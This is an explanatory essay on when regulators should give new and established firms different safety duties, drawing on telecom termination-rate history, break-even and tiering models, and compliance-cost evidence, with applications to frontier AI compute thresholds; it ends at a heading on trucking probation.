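# When safety rules may differ for new and established software firms: the tests, and their use for ride-hailing, platforms and frontier AI

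## What it means to give new and established firms different safety duties

Asymmetric obligations are legal duties that differ between firms serving the same market, or markets so close that customers move between them. A city creates them when it requires fingerprint checks for taxi drivers but accepts name searches for ride-hailing drivers. A legislature does so when it requires the largest social networks, but not small ones, to audit their risks. Lawmakers must now decide whether duties should also differ among companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), some of which did not exist five years ago.

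A new entrant is a firm that has recently begun to operate in a market, whatever its size or funding. An incumbent is a firm that was already established there when the entrant arrived. Both terms describe a firm's position in one market, so a forty-year-old bank that launches a taxi app is a new entrant in the taxi market.

### Lighter duties and heavier ones

People tend to hear "different duties for new firms" as leniency, and often it is. A regulator can exempt newcomers from a duty outright, or give them a transition period, after which the duty applies in full. But regulators also treat newcomers more harshly. They can put a new firm on probation, with extra inspections or reports during its first months. They can demand a licence before the first sale. In law everyone needs the licence, but incumbents already hold theirs, so on any given day the people filling in forms and waiting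 for an answer are newcomers. Grandfathering means sparing existing firms or products from a rule that new ones must meet, as when a government writes an emission limit for power stations and applies it only to those that open after a certain date. (Owners then have a reason to keep the old stations running, which is a standard complaint against the practice.)

A transition period helps new firms if it gives recent entrants, say, three extra years to comply. If it gives those years to products already on sale, it is temporary grandfathering and helps established firms, because a firm that enters during the period must comply from its first day while its older rivals need not.

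### Four things a rule can sort firms by

A legislator who wants to "go easy on new firms" needs a criterion that an official can check. It could be the date the firm entered the market, its size, the type of activity it carries out, or how dangerous its product is. People tend to blur these together because a typical new firm is also small and its product reaches few people. These traits often don't go together in AI, where a new firm may be large or have a dangerous product.

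Take two invented companies. One is an AI laboratory that opened a year ago. It has 120 employees, $4 billion from investors and no revenue, and it is training a model that it hopes will match the best in the world. The other is a thirty-year-old firm that sells accounting programs to dentists. It has 5,000 employees and yearly sales of $900 million, and the worst thing its product is likely to cause is a wrong tax return. Six simple rules would treat them like this:

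| Rule | AI laboratory | Accounting-software firm |
|---|---|---|
| Exempts firms in their first three years | exempt | covered |
| Covers firms with yearly sales above $500 million | exempt | covered |
| Covers firms with more than 500 employees | exempt | covered |
| Covers firms worth more than $1 billion | covered | covered |
| Covers firms that train general-purpose AI models | covered | exempt |
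| Covers firms whose product could cause mass casualties | covered, if tests find that its model could | exempt |

Rules based on age, sales or staff all exempt the laboratory and cover the accounting firm, which is backwards if the purpose is safety. A legislator could unintentionally cause this by copying a small-business exemption from tax or employment law. Valuation is also a measure of size, but it gives a different result from sales and staff, so "size" is not a single criterion until someone chooses the measure.

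A safety regulator's real concern is danger, which is the hardest of the four to observe. A firm's founding date is in the company register, but finding out whether a product is dangerous takes testing, which may miss things or come too late. Rule-writers therefore use the other three as stand-ins, usually by setting a threshold in revenue, users, computing or years above or below which a duty applies. Size is a decent stand-in for danger where harm grows with the number of customers, as with a hygiene problem at a restaurant chain, but a poor one where a single copy of the product could do great damage.

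### The telephone precedent

The vocabulary for giving competing firms different duties comes from telephone regulation. In 1980 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) classed long-distance companies with significant power over prices as "dominant" and the rest as "nondominant", and it put far more controls on the dominant ones. AT&T, which had supplied virtually all American long-distance calls until 1969, still carried over ninety percent of the traffic. Kaserman and Mayo's *Competition and Asymmetric Regulation in Long-Distance Telecommunications* gives the usual definition of asymmetric regulation, which is the policy of applying different regulatory constraints to firms that compete in the same market. It argued that AT&T no longer had the market power that had justified the policy. AT&T had submitted an earlier version of the article to the FCC, which reclassified the company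 as nondominant in October 1995.

The FCC sorted firms by market power, which is closely related to size, and faced a problem that affects any threshold of this kind. Haring (1984), in a working paper for the FCC, warned that asymmetric regulation weakens the already loose link between a firm's market share and its market power. A company under tight price controls can lose customers to uncontrolled rivals, or keep them, for reasons that have little to do with its market power. Officials who watched AT&T's share to decide when to lift the controls might therefore act too late or too soon.

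European regulators later sorted mobile operators by date of entry. When a customer of one network calls a customer of another, only the second network can complete the call. It charges the caller's network a wholesale price per minute, the termination rate, which the caller's network recovers in its own prices. The person who answers pays nothing, and so has no reason to choose a network with a low rate. Each operator therefore has a monopoly over calls to its own subscribers, as the European Commission's *Review of the Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/654 setting EU-wide maximum termination rates* (2026) sets out, and regulators responded by capping the rate.

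Many regulators set a higher cap on what new phone companies could charge other networks for connecting calls. Suppose an incumbent may charge 4 cents a minute and an entrant 6 cents, and their customers call each other for 100 million minutes in each direction. The incumbent pays the entrant €6 million and receives €4 million, so it pays a net €2 million to its new rival.

The argument for this was that a network with few customers has a high cost per minute, and extra income early on might keep a newcomer alive until it can compete hard. The European Regulators Group, in which national telecoms regulators coordinated their policies, accepted that argument only for a limited period. ERG (2008) objected that efficient operators end up subsidising inefficient ones, and that a regulator that lets this go on too long encourages inefficient firms to enter. It asked "How long a new entrant is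 a new entrant?", an awkward question that any rule based on newness has to answer, and wanted regulators to commit to a sunset clause.

The European Commission's *Regulatory Treatment of Fixed and Mobile Termination Rates in the EU* (2009), a non-binding recommendation to national regulators, made equal rates the norm but allowed exceptions for new mobile operators for up to four years after market entry. Recent entry alone did not qualify an operator. It also had to be below efficient scale, with demonstrably higher unit costs than a modelled efficient operator, and the regulator had to have found obstacles to entry and growth in the retail market. The Commission derived the four-year limit from an estimate that a mobile entrant needs three to four years to win 15 to 20 percent of the market. Newcomers in fixed-line telephony got no such allowance, because they could start on dense routes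 or rent parts of the incumbents' networks.

By 2009 the higher rates had lasted much longer than that in many places. Sidak, Vassallo and Sabetti (2017), in *Did Asymmetric Mobile Termination Rates Help Entrants Gain Market Share?*, list eleven European countries that allowed them, with the year they began and the year rates became equal. The higher rates lasted from six years in Austria and Finland to fifteen in Germany. In November 2009 the European Commission (2009) asked the Polish regulator not to prolong the advantage of P4, the country's newest mobile operator, which charged about 1.5 times as much as its competitors.

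It is unclear whether the money helped the entrants. Sidak and colleagues compared 34 mobile operators, most of which entered between 1998 and 2003, using about nine years of data on each. Sixteen operated under rates that favoured entrants and eighteen under equal rates. The researchers estimated how an entrant's long-run market share varied with the size of its rate advantage, controlling for market concentration and how many people already had a phone when the entrant arrived. The estimated effect was slightly negative and far from statistically significant. Because regulators might have been helping entrants that were going to struggle anyway, they repeated the analysis using EU membership to predict which countries would adopt the policy. The result was again insignificant. This second method works only if EU membership has no other effect on how a mobile entrant fares, which is a strong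 assumption.

Sidak and colleagues, writing in a journal named after Sidak's own consultancy, conclude that the policy failed, but their data look too thin to support that. For an entrant allowed to charge 50 percent more than its rivals, the standard errors in their simpler estimate give a 95 percent range from about nine points of market share lost to about eight gained. They also studied only firms that entered, so they could not tell whether the promise of higher rates attracted firms that would otherwise have stayed out. Benzoni, Vuong and Baranes (2011), in *How Does European Termination Rate Regulation Impact Mobile Operator Performance?*, studied only European operators and reported strong support for the European rules, but they assessed the gradual cuts in rates together with the entrants' advantage. Nobody seems to have shown whether that advantage made a lasting difference.

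The European Union has since dropped the distinction. A single cap now covers mobile calls across the EU, and it has been 0.2 euro cents a minute since January 2024.

The discussion so far has been about competition. When a regulator lets a new phone company charge more, rivals and callers lose small sums of money, but when it lets a new firm skip a safety check, the resulting accidents harm customers and bystanders who may not know that the firm was exempt. Telephone regulators came closer to dealing with safety when they set standards for service quality, such as how fast a company must repair a dead line. Clements (1998), in *Quality-of-Service and Market Implications of Asymmetric Standards in Telecommunications*, reported that about 45 US states had such standards. Thirty applied them equally to all firms, and some others held incumbents to stricter ones. Clements wrote that stricter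 standards for incumbents attract competitors, whereas equal standards leave room only for competitors that are efficient and offer something people want. He recommended one minimum for all firms, partly to protect public safety, and would let them compete on price and quality above it. Schankerman (1996), in *Symmetric regulation for competitive telecommunications*, had already argued more broadly that every form of asymmetric regulation favours some firms or technologies.

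### Frontier AI developers, compute and FLOP

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. A general-purpose model can write computer code, answer medical questions and translate a contract, and its developer does not fix its use in advance. The term does not cover the much larger number of software firms that build products on such models without training any themselves.

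Training is the stage at which a developer makes the model, which is a very large collection of numbers. Computers run example text through the model, compare its output with the correct output, adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this for weeks or months. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes, mostly multiplications and additions, is the training compute. Its unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one piece of arithmetic on numbers with a decimal point. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need nearly 3,200 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. Ten thousand such chips running together at full speed would need about 116 days.

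A compute threshold sets the line at a number like that, and several frontier AI statutes use one. It mixes several of the four criteria. It applies to an activity, training a very large model, and it also tracks size as measured by spending, because operations cost money. Regulators mainly use it as a proxy for danger, because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, which is an advantage over testing a finished model. The firm's age and sales don't matter, so the year-old laboratory crosses the line if its model is large enough, and the accounting firm stays below it. A fixed threshold becomes less effective over time, because engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from fewer operations and more capable models then fall below it.

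### Two comparisons that are easy to mix up

Arguments about duties for AI companies often confuse two questions: whether AI developers should have safety duties that other software firms do not, and whether new firms should have different duties from established ones. The answer to the first depends on what the firms do and how much harm they could cause, not on when they were founded. If frontier models can do damage that accounting programs can't, a frontier AI developer should have heavier duties than an accounting software firm, whether the developer was founded last year or in 1996.

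The other question is whether a new AI developer should have lighter or heavier duties than an established one. Suppose the laboratory has a rival that has trained large models for ten years. Both do the same kind of work, so the case for treating them differently must rest on some other difference. The newcomer may find a fixed set of paperwork harder to afford, which favors lighter duties. It may also be more likely to make a mistake that the older company made and corrected years ago, which favors heavier ones.

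A legislature can decide separately whether to treat industries differently and whether to treat new and established firms within an industry differently. It could put the same heavy duties on every frontier AI developer, whether one year old or ten, and none on accounting software firms. An argument for one distinction does not necessarily justify the other. "AI companies are young and need room to grow" compares AI companies with older software firms, so it doesn't justify exempting only young AI companies, which would give them an advantage over older ones. A firm can also be established in one industry and new to another. If a thirty-year-old accounting software firm decides to train a frontier model, it becomes a new entrant in AI, with a large legal department but no experience of the work.

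## The cost-benefit test for exempting small or new firms

In cost-benefit analysis, a regulator imposes a safety duty only if the harm it prevents is greater than its total cost to everyone, including the firm. The usual argument for exempting a small or new firm, that it can't afford the duty, isn't enough on its own to justify an exemption under this test. Regulators normally apply the test once to a whole industry. If they apply it separately to each size of firm, they may find that a duty is worth its cost for large firms but not for small ones.

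### The break-even size

Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* (2004) splits the cost of obeying a rule into a fixed compliance cost, which does not grow with the firm's output, and a variable cost, which does. In his example, an imaginary agency orders makers of basketball shoes to limit how high the shoes let a player jump. Every manufacturer has to work out what the order means and redesign its shoes, which costs about the same for a thousand pairs as for a million. The extra material in each shoe is a variable cost, because a firm that sells twice as many pairs buys twice as much of it.

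Almost every real rule also imposes some fixed costs. A company that offers shares to the American public must file a disclosure document, and much of the lawyers' and accountants' work on it is the same for a small offering as for one of $100 million. Even a minimum-wage law, whose main cost is wages, requires employers to set up a system for recording hours. Economists say that compliance has economies of scale when its cost per unit falls as the firm grows.

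Bradford argued that the benefit of a rule, unlike its cost, is almost entirely variable, since it depends on how much of the harmful activity the firm carries out. For example, a chimney filter prevents no pollution if the factory produces nothing.

Let F be the yearly fixed cost, a the variable cost per unit, b the harm avoided per unit and S the number of units. Regulating a firm wastes money if F + aS > bS. When b > a, this means that S is below the break-even size, F/(b − a).

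Suppose a regulator wants makers of a kitchen appliance to run a safety-testing programme that costs each firm $2 million a year plus $1 per unit sold. The programme reduces the average harm each unit causes to other people, mostly from fires, from $8 to $3. This avoids $5 of harm per unit, so the break-even size is $2 million divided by ($5 − $1), or 500,000 units a year.

| Units sold per year | Cost of complying | Harm avoided | Net result |
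|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $2.1 million | $0.5 million | −$1.6 million |
| 500,000 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 0 |
| 2,000,000 | $4.0 million | $10.0 million | +$6.0 million |

The smallest firm spends $21 per unit to prevent $5 of harm, and the largest spends $2.

An exemption for small firms is efficient if the rule does more net good with the exemption than without it. Helping small firms survive is a side effect and does not make the exemption efficient. Bradford accepted the objection that large firms do nearly everything more cheaply, and that nobody asks the government to protect small bakeries from the lower price a big one pays for flour.

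He also argued that every rule with a fixed cost F has some break-even size, whatever the exact shape of the cost and benefit curves. As a firm's size approaches zero, the benefit of regulating it approaches zero while the cost approaches F, so costs exceed benefits for a small enough firm.

This proof has two weak points. One is that if a rule has no fixed cost, F is zero and there may be no size worth exempting. A study for the US Small Business Administration, which Bradford cites, found close to no fixed cost in most of the construction trades covered by a federal lead-exposure standard, where costs rose in proportion to the number of workers.

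The other weak point matters more for dangerous products. The proof works only if the benefit falls to zero as the firm shrinks, but some harms don't depend on how much a firm sells. Suppose each appliance maker also stores a chemical that might explode, and the duty cuts the expected damage by $3 million a year even at the smallest factory. The benefit is then $3 million plus $5 per unit, against a cost of $2 million plus $1 per unit, so no firm is small enough to exempt. A year-old AI laboratory with no sales and a dangerous model would be in a similar position.

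A regulator can avoid part of this problem by choosing the right measure of firm size. Bradford advised using whatever quantity increases the rule's benefit, such as hours worked for a minimum wage rule or dollars raised for a rule on share offerings. He would accept a proxy, such as sales instead of pollution, if the two are closely correlated.

### If small firms do more harm per unit

The 500,000 figure assumes that an appliance from a small firm is as dangerous as one from a large firm. The law professor Richard Pierce argued in 1998 that small businesses cause a disproportionate share of the wrongs that regulation is supposed to prevent. He conceded that this is partly because regulators exempt them, but thought their share would be disproportionate even without the exemptions. One possible reason is that small firms are often judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay for the harm they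 may cause, so liability deters them only weakly.

The formula can account for this objection. If the duty avoids $30 of harm per unit at small firms instead of $5, the break-even size falls to $2 million divided by 29, or about 69,000 units. A firm that sells 100,000 units would then prevent $3 million of harm at a cost of $2.1 million, so the regulator should cover it. For a firm of that size, the duty breaks even when it avoids $21 of harm per unit. Small firms would therefore have to be about four times as dangerous as the original example assumed, which may or may not be plausible for kitchen appliances.

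Bradford replied to Pierce that if small firms do more harm per unit, the exemption shrinks but does not disappear. A firm that sells 10,000 units, for example, would still spend about $2 million to prevent $300,000 of harm. The same holds for the opposite view, which Bradford associated with Ralph Nader, that big business does most of the damage.

Pierce also argued that a rule is good if its total benefits exceed its total costs and should not exist otherwise. This test overlooks the possibility of a better rule. Suppose an industry has ten firms that sell 100,000 units each and one that sells 10 million, all equally dangerous per unit. A duty that covers every firm prevents $55 million of harm at a cost of $33 million, so it passes Pierce's test with a net benefit of $22 million. A duty that covers only the large firm prevents $50 million of harm at a cost of $12 million, for a net benefit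 of $38 million. Bradford's reply is persuasive here, although Pierce could still be right in practice if small firms are several times as dangerous per unit.

### The cost of the exemption

Exempting the ten small firms saves $21 million in compliance costs but allows $5 million in harm that the rule would have prevented, for a net gain of $16 million. In a companion article, Bradford (2004) argued that an exemption is not justified merely because the cost of regulating a group exceeds the benefit. The gain must also exceed the cost of drawing and policing the line, so in the appliance industry the exemption is worthwhile only if that cost is below $16 million.

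Some of these costs fall on the regulator, who must write a more complicated rule and check that firms claiming to be small really are. Firms have to find out whether the rule applies to them. Customers who care whether anyone has tested the appliance may have to find out which sellers the rule covers. Firms also spend money on getting below the size threshold.

Including these costs lowers the exemption threshold. Suppose they come to $400,000 a year for each exempt firm. Regulating a firm that sells 450,000 units would cost $2.45 million and prevent $2.25 million of harm, so exempting it would save $200,000 but add $400,000 in other costs. The new break-even point is 400,000 units. If the added costs were $2 million per exempt firm, equal to the fixed cost of the duty, the regulator should exempt nobody.

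The costs also depend on how many rules there are. Bradford imagined ten regulations, nine of which do more harm than good when applied to tiny firms, while the tenth does slightly more good than harm. Exempting tiny firms from all ten could be better than exempting them from nine, because the firms would no longer have to work out which ones apply. Conversely, if only one of the ten is wasteful for tiny firms, it may be better to apply them all.

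### Several lines instead of one

Instead of exempting small firms entirely, a regulator can tier a rule, which means giving firms of different sizes different versions of it. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, showed that if compliance has economies of scale, tiered rules can in some circumstances be Pareto-superior to uniform ones, meaning that someone gains and nobody loses. In their model, the regulator taxes harmful activity, and collecting the tax costs both the firm and the agency money.

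Suppose the appliance regulator adds a lighter duty, a simple checklist that costs $120,000 a year plus 50 cents a unit and avoids $2 of harm per unit. The checklist breaks even at 80,000 units, so the ten small firms should do it even though they are much too small for the full programme. Bradford made the general point that a light tier lowers the size below which a firm should be wholly exempt, but not to zero.

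A regulator that adds a light tier should also raise the threshold for the full duty. At 500,000 units the full programme only breaks even, while the checklist yields a net benefit of $630,000. The full programme does better than the checklist only above 752,000 units. Leaving the threshold at 500,000 would therefore require too much of firms between 500,000 and 752,000 units.

Brock and Evans also warned that tiering keeps inefficient small businesses going and tempts larger ones to become inefficiently small. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) points out that their model assumes the government can observe how efficient each firm is. This makes the temptation easier to manage in the model than in practice, where a regulator sees a firm's output but can't readily tell whether the firm is naturally small or staying small to avoid a duty.

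### Firms that change size to avoid the duty

The analysis so far has held each firm's size fixed. Bradford relaxed this a little by insisting that the cost in the formula is the cost of the firm's cheapest response, which may not be compliance. Suppose five identical firms would each face a compliance cost of 100 to produce a benefit of 90, which would justify exempting them if they stayed separate. If they could merge at a cost of 50, and the combined firm would produce a benefit of 450 at a compliance cost of 350, society would come out 50 ahead, so the regulator should not exempt them. Closing down can also be the cheapest response, and Bradford would accept it where the benefit of the rule exceeds the cost of losing the firm.

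Kaplow went further by letting every firm choose its output knowing the exemption threshold. Firms in his model have different production costs but sell at the same fixed price. A firm is exempt unless its output exceeds the threshold. Compliance reduces the harm per unit but doesn't eliminate it.

With the threshold at 500,000 appliances, the most efficient firms produce well above it and comply. Others would like to produce a bit more than 500,000 but stop exactly there, because one more appliance would add $2.5 million in compliance costs. The least efficient firms produce fewer than 500,000 and behave as if the rule didn't exist.

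A firm that is just indifferent between complying and stopping at the line makes the same profit from 600,000 regulated units as from 500,000 exempt ones. If it shrinks, it saves $2.6 million in compliance costs (the $2 million fixed cost plus $1 on each of 600,000 units). Since its profit stays the same, it must also lose $2.6 million in earnings, before compliance costs, on the 100,000 units it no longer makes.

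When the firm shrinks, society gains and loses the same amounts as the firm. The people who did the testing and paperwork can do $2.6 million worth of other work, but 100,000 appliances that were worth $2.6 million more to their buyers than they cost to make are no longer made. These amounts cancel, leaving the harm to other people, which the firm leaves out of its calculation. That harm rises from $1.8 million (600,000 units at $3) to $4.0 million (500,000 units at $8), so society is $2.2 million worse off.

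The cancellation is exact only for the indifferent firm, but that is the firm that matters for placing the line, because its decision changes when the regulator moves the line slightly. The cancellation also depends on the price fairly measuring what buyers get from an extra unit. Kaplow kept the price constant for simplicity, and expected the effects to be smaller but mostly in the same direction if it could move.

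Raising the line also lets the firms stuck at it expand. Suppose raising it by 10,000 units persuades one more firm to shrink, at a social cost of about $2.2 million, and lets twenty others make 10,000 more units each. If each extra unit is worth $15 more than it costs to produce, the gain is $7 per unit after subtracting the $8 of harm, or $1.4 million in total, and the regulator should leave the line alone. If each is worth $20 more than it costs, the total is $2.4 million and the regulator should raise the line.

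Higher compliance costs need not justify a larger exemption, because the indifferent firm's savings cancel against its lost output and so drop out of that comparison. In the simple formula, raising the fixed cost from $2 million to $3 million moves the break-even size from 500,000 to 750,000 units. In Kaplow's model, it changes which firm is indifferent between complying and shrinking. The new one is more efficient and might make 700,000 units if it complied. By shrinking, it would save $3.7 million in compliance costs and lose $3.7 million from lower output, while harm would rise from $2.1 million to $4.0 million. That is a slightly smaller loss than before, which favours a higher line. However, the higher cost also changes the number of firms on the point of shrinking and the mix of firms stopped at the line, and Kaplow showed that the overall effect can go either way.

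A firm that sells 100,000 appliances a year at a profit of $500,000 would close if it had to comply. It was a clear candidate for exemption in the table. If the regulator refuses, the firm closes, and society loses the $500,000 profit but avoids $800,000 of harm. The result is the same whether compliance would have cost $2.1 million or $21 million, because nobody pays it. Kaplow found that where exempt output is harmful enough, it is best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. The example ignores the costs to the owner and workers of finding other work, which could easily exceed the $300,000 difference.

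Shrinking can also help society, though it is usually seen as a regrettable side effect, because the firm makes fewer units and even regulated units do some harm. In the appliance case, shrinking reduces total harm if the line is below three-eighths of what the firm would have produced under regulation. A firm that drops from 600,000 regulated units to 200,000 exempt ones reduces harm from $1.8 million to $1.6 million. Shrinking also helps if the duty achieves little. If testing only reduced harm from $8 to $7 a unit, a firm that shrank from 600,000 units to 500,000 would reduce total harm from $4.2 million to $4.0 million. Kaplow found cases in which a rule is worth having although no firm complies with it, because large firms limit their output to stay under the line.

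Taxes would work better than a size cutoff. If the government charged firms $8 for each exempt unit and $3 for each regulated one, they would pay for all the harm they cause, and Kaplow showed that the government could then let each firm choose whether to comply. An appliance maker whose output didn't change would find compliance cheaper above 500,000 units, the same break-even size as before. Governments seldom tax output this way, so regulators usually have to set a cutoff without knowing the harm per exempt unit or how many firms are close to shrinking. Kaplow's results are therefore more useful for showing the limits of the simple formula than for replacing it.

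### What firms spend, and how they respond to lines

Bradford reviewed the many studies of economies of scale in compliance and concluded that these economies exist for many regulations, come mainly from fixed costs and last beyond the first years of a new rule. One estimate in his review put the cost of federal regulation in 2000 at $6,975 per employee for firms with fewer than twenty workers, 60 percent more than for larger firms. The Small Business Administration, which advocates for small firms, paid for many of these studies. Some of them relied on companies' own reports of what they spent, which companies have a reason to exaggerate.

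Bradford also pointed out the more basic difficulty that many rules already exempt small firms or require less of them, so a comparison of what small and large firms spend compares firms under different rules. He suspected that this was why some studies, including Brock and Evans's 1986 study of pollution control, found no substantial economies of scale.

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, estimated compliance costs without asking companies to report them. They rated how closely each of 19,636 work tasks in a US database of occupations relates to complying with regulation. They then combined the ratings with government survey data on staff and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014 to calculate the share of each firm's wage bill that goes on compliance. The average firm spent 1.34 percent under their strictest definition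 and 3.33 percent under a broad one that includes tax work.

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Firms of that size spend a share about 47 percent greater than the smallest firms' and 18 percent greater than the largest firms'. If the smallest firms spent 1 percent, a 500-employee firm would spend about 1.47 percent and a very large one about 1.25 percent. The journal version (*Review of Financial Studies*, April 2026) has the same two comparisons.

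The smallest firms spend less on compliance mainly because the law requires less of them, so their lower spending doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that regulation hits small firms hardest. According to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* (2024), a summary of the work, differences in legal requirements account for 97 percent of the gap between small and medium-sized firms in the researchers' model. The researchers found no sign that inspectors were more lenient with small firms. The rising part of the curve therefore mostly reflects existing exemptions and can't show what small firms would pay without them.

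The fall above 500 employees fits the theory of fixed costs, and Trebbi and colleagues found that large firms concentrate compliance work among specialists. But the fall is modest. If a 500-employee firm and a very large one faced identical duties, an 18 percent gap would mean that fixed costs made up only about 15 percent of the smaller firm's spending on compliance staff. The true share is probably higher, because some rules apply only to large or publicly traded companies and raise the largest firms' spending. The measure also omits the one-off cost of learning the rules and building a compliance system, which is probably the largest fixed cost for a new firm.

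Regulation also seems to be associated with fewer small firms. *Regulation, Entrepreneurship, and Firm Size*, by Chambers, McLaughlin and Richards, compared US industries over several decades, using a count of the restrictions in federal regulations. A 10 percent increase in the restrictions on an industry was associated with a fall of about 0.5 percent in its number of small firms (about fifty in an industry with 10,000 of them), and with no similar change in the number of large ones. The market-oriented Mercatus Center published the study, which shows only an association and does not measure whether the firms that disappeared were doing more harm than good.

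The evidence that firms respond to size thresholds is fairly strong. Economists call it bunching when an unusual number of firms are just under a threshold. French firms must obey additional labour regulations once they have fifty employees, and Kaplow cites two studies of the resulting distortions, by Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen and by Gourio and Roys. Trebbi and colleagues describe a broader European pattern of too many firms below an efficient size and too few mid-sized firms. In the United States, Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found that companies stayed small to avoid stricter securities reporting. Another study in Kaplow's survey found that these companies' reports were of lower quality than those of companies only moderately larger, so the exemption did investors some harm.

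Production can also move to exempt firms without any firm shrinking. Becker and Henderson found evidence that American air-quality rules shifted production towards new small plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this shift contributed to worse air. Exit can matter as much as Kaplow's model suggests. Researchers found that regulation of American chlorine manufacturing reduced pollution mainly by driving out firms that used the dirtier technology.

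A regulator cannot work out from this where to put the line in a particular industry. *Regulation and small business*, a paper by Douglas and Land Pejoska for the Australian Treasury, sensibly concludes that tiering can increase a rule's net benefit but also discourage small firms from growing. Which effect is larger depends on the costs and benefits in the industry.

### Age instead of size

Most of this literature is about small firms rather than new ones, and governments have written exemptions into law on the same basis. The US Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to consider exemptions or reduced standards for small businesses. *Reform the Regulatory Flexibility Act to Benefit New Firms* (2018), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that this protects businesses that are usually less productive and pay lower wages. ITIF wanted Congress to refocus the law on businesses less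 than two years old, and even to consider exempting them from most regulations while they get started.

A firm's age can affect the inputs to the break-even formula, although age is not itself an input. A new firm's costs are high at the start because it has to learn the rules and build a compliance system from nothing. A temporary exemption mostly postpones that expense. Only firms that fail before the exemption ends avoid it altogether.

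Suppose a duty has a one-off set-up cost of $3 million, then costs $1 a unit and avoids $5 of harm a unit. The government exempts firms for their first three years, and half of them close when the exemption ends. Those firms never pay the $3 million. The survivors pay it three years late, which saves each of them about $600,000 at 8 percent interest. The average saving is $1.8 million per firm. The public loses a net $4 on every unit sold during the three years, so the exemption's benefits exceed its costs only for new firms that sell fewer than 150,000 units a year. An exemption for a new firm with heavy investment and a million customers would easily fail the test.

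Schwartz, in *The law and economics of scaled equity market regulation*, reached a similar view of American securities rules, which give some companies relief because they are small and others because they only recently sold shares to the public. He found a good case for lighter duties on small companies, because a rule does less good when it protects less invested money. He thought the evidence on young companies was inconclusive. Their inexperience probably makes compliance more expensive, but a new company may also be a front for a short-lived fraud, which makes regulating it more valuable. He added that many young companies are small and would get relief for that reason anyway.

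## Reasons to be stricter with new operators, and the evidence

The case for giving newcomers heavier safety duties than incumbents goes beyond Schwartz's worry that a young company may be a front for fraud. A newcomer has no safety record and may be unable to pay for the harm an accident causes. It can design safety into its plant or product from the start, which usually costs less than adding it later. If its industry is also young, strict rules meet less organised opposition than they would ten years later.

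### No safety record

Suppose firms in some industry average one serious accident per ten firm-years (a firm-year is one firm operating for one year). The regulator knows this average but not how safe a particular newcomer is. Statisticians often use the gamma-Poisson model for this problem. In the Poisson part, a firm's accidents happen at random at a steady yearly rate λ, so its probability of getting through t years without one is e^(−λt). The gamma part is a family of curves that describe how λ varies from firm to firm. One of the simplest gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−10λ), so low rates are common, high ones are rare, and the average is 1/10.

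Suppose a firm runs for twenty years without an accident. A dangerous firm would probably not manage this, so the regulator multiplies the weight of each rate λ by e^(−20λ), the probability of twenty clean years at that rate. The product is e^(−30λ), the same curve with 30 in place of 10, and its average is 1/30. In effect, the regulator starts with one imaginary accident in ten imaginary years, then adds the firm's real accidents and real years. Twenty years with one accident would therefore give 2/30.

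A clean record lowers the estimate less when firms are much alike. Such an industry could be represented by five imaginary accidents in fifty imaginary years, which also average one accident in ten years. Twenty clean years would then lower the estimate only to 5/70, or one accident in fourteen years.

In this model, new firms are on average no more dangerous than established ones. With the original curve, a third of new firms go twenty years without an accident, and their true rates average one accident every thirty years. The other two thirds average one every seven and a half years, so the whole group still averages one every ten. The regulator can use accident records to tell safer established firms from more dangerous ones, but it cannot yet do this for new firms. New firms are more dangerous as a group only if firms learn from experience or if the dangerous ones go out of business.

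A new firm's lack of a safety record can justify extra checks for a while. Suppose extra inspections cost $200,000 a year per firm and halve its accident rate, and an accident does $5 million of harm. At a newcomer with an estimated rate of one accident in 10 years, the inspections prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year, which is more than they cost. At an established firm with an estimated rate of one in 30 years, they prevent only about $83,000, well below their cost.

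The regulator also has to allow for the fact that a record built up under inspection shows how a firm behaves when inspectors are watching. If inspections halve the accident rate, a clean year under inspection counts as only half a year of evidence about how the firm would perform without them. After five clean years, the estimated accident rate without inspections falls to one in 12.5 years. At that rate the benefits of inspection only just cover the cost, so inspections should end. A firm that had one accident in those five years would stay under inspection for thirty years. The argument therefore supports checks that expire on a date that depends on the firm's conduct.

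A firm's track record is weak evidence of its risk of a rare disaster. If firms average one accident per thousand firm-years, twenty years without an accident lower the estimate of a firm's annual risk only from 1/1,000 to 1/1,020. An incumbent's clean record is then almost worthless as evidence, so a newcomer's lack of one is a poor reason to treat it differently. The regulator would need evidence from more frequent events, such as failed inspections or near misses.

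### Too poor to pay

Liability makes a firm careful only up to the amount it could lose. Suppose a haulage company might cause a $10 million accident, and spending $300,000 a year on maintenance would cut the yearly chance from 10 percent to 5 percent. The maintenance would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year, which is more than it costs. A company worth $50 million would pay for it, because it would otherwise owe that $500,000 in expected damages. A company worth $1 million is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. It can lose no more than $1 million, so the maintenance would save it only $50,000 a year, and it would skip it.

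The risk that a firm can't pay for the harm it causes is a reason to be strict with poor firms, whatever their age. A year-old AI laboratory with $4 billion could pay for most accidents, while a family haulier with two mortgaged trucks could not, even after forty years in business. Requiring insurance or a minimum amount of capital addresses the problem more directly than a rule about age. Insurers that charge careless companies more also give them a reason to be careful.

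A firm's age matters where new firms disappear quickly, because a victim gets little from suing a company that has closed. In *New Entrant Training and Testing*, a presentation by the federal agency that regulates truck safety, Stowe (2024) reported that 22.5 percent of one large group of new US carriers had become inactive within 600 days. Some carriers, known in the trade as chameleon carriers, close to escape a bad record and register again as new companies. They count as new under any rule based on registration date.

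### Trucking companies on probation

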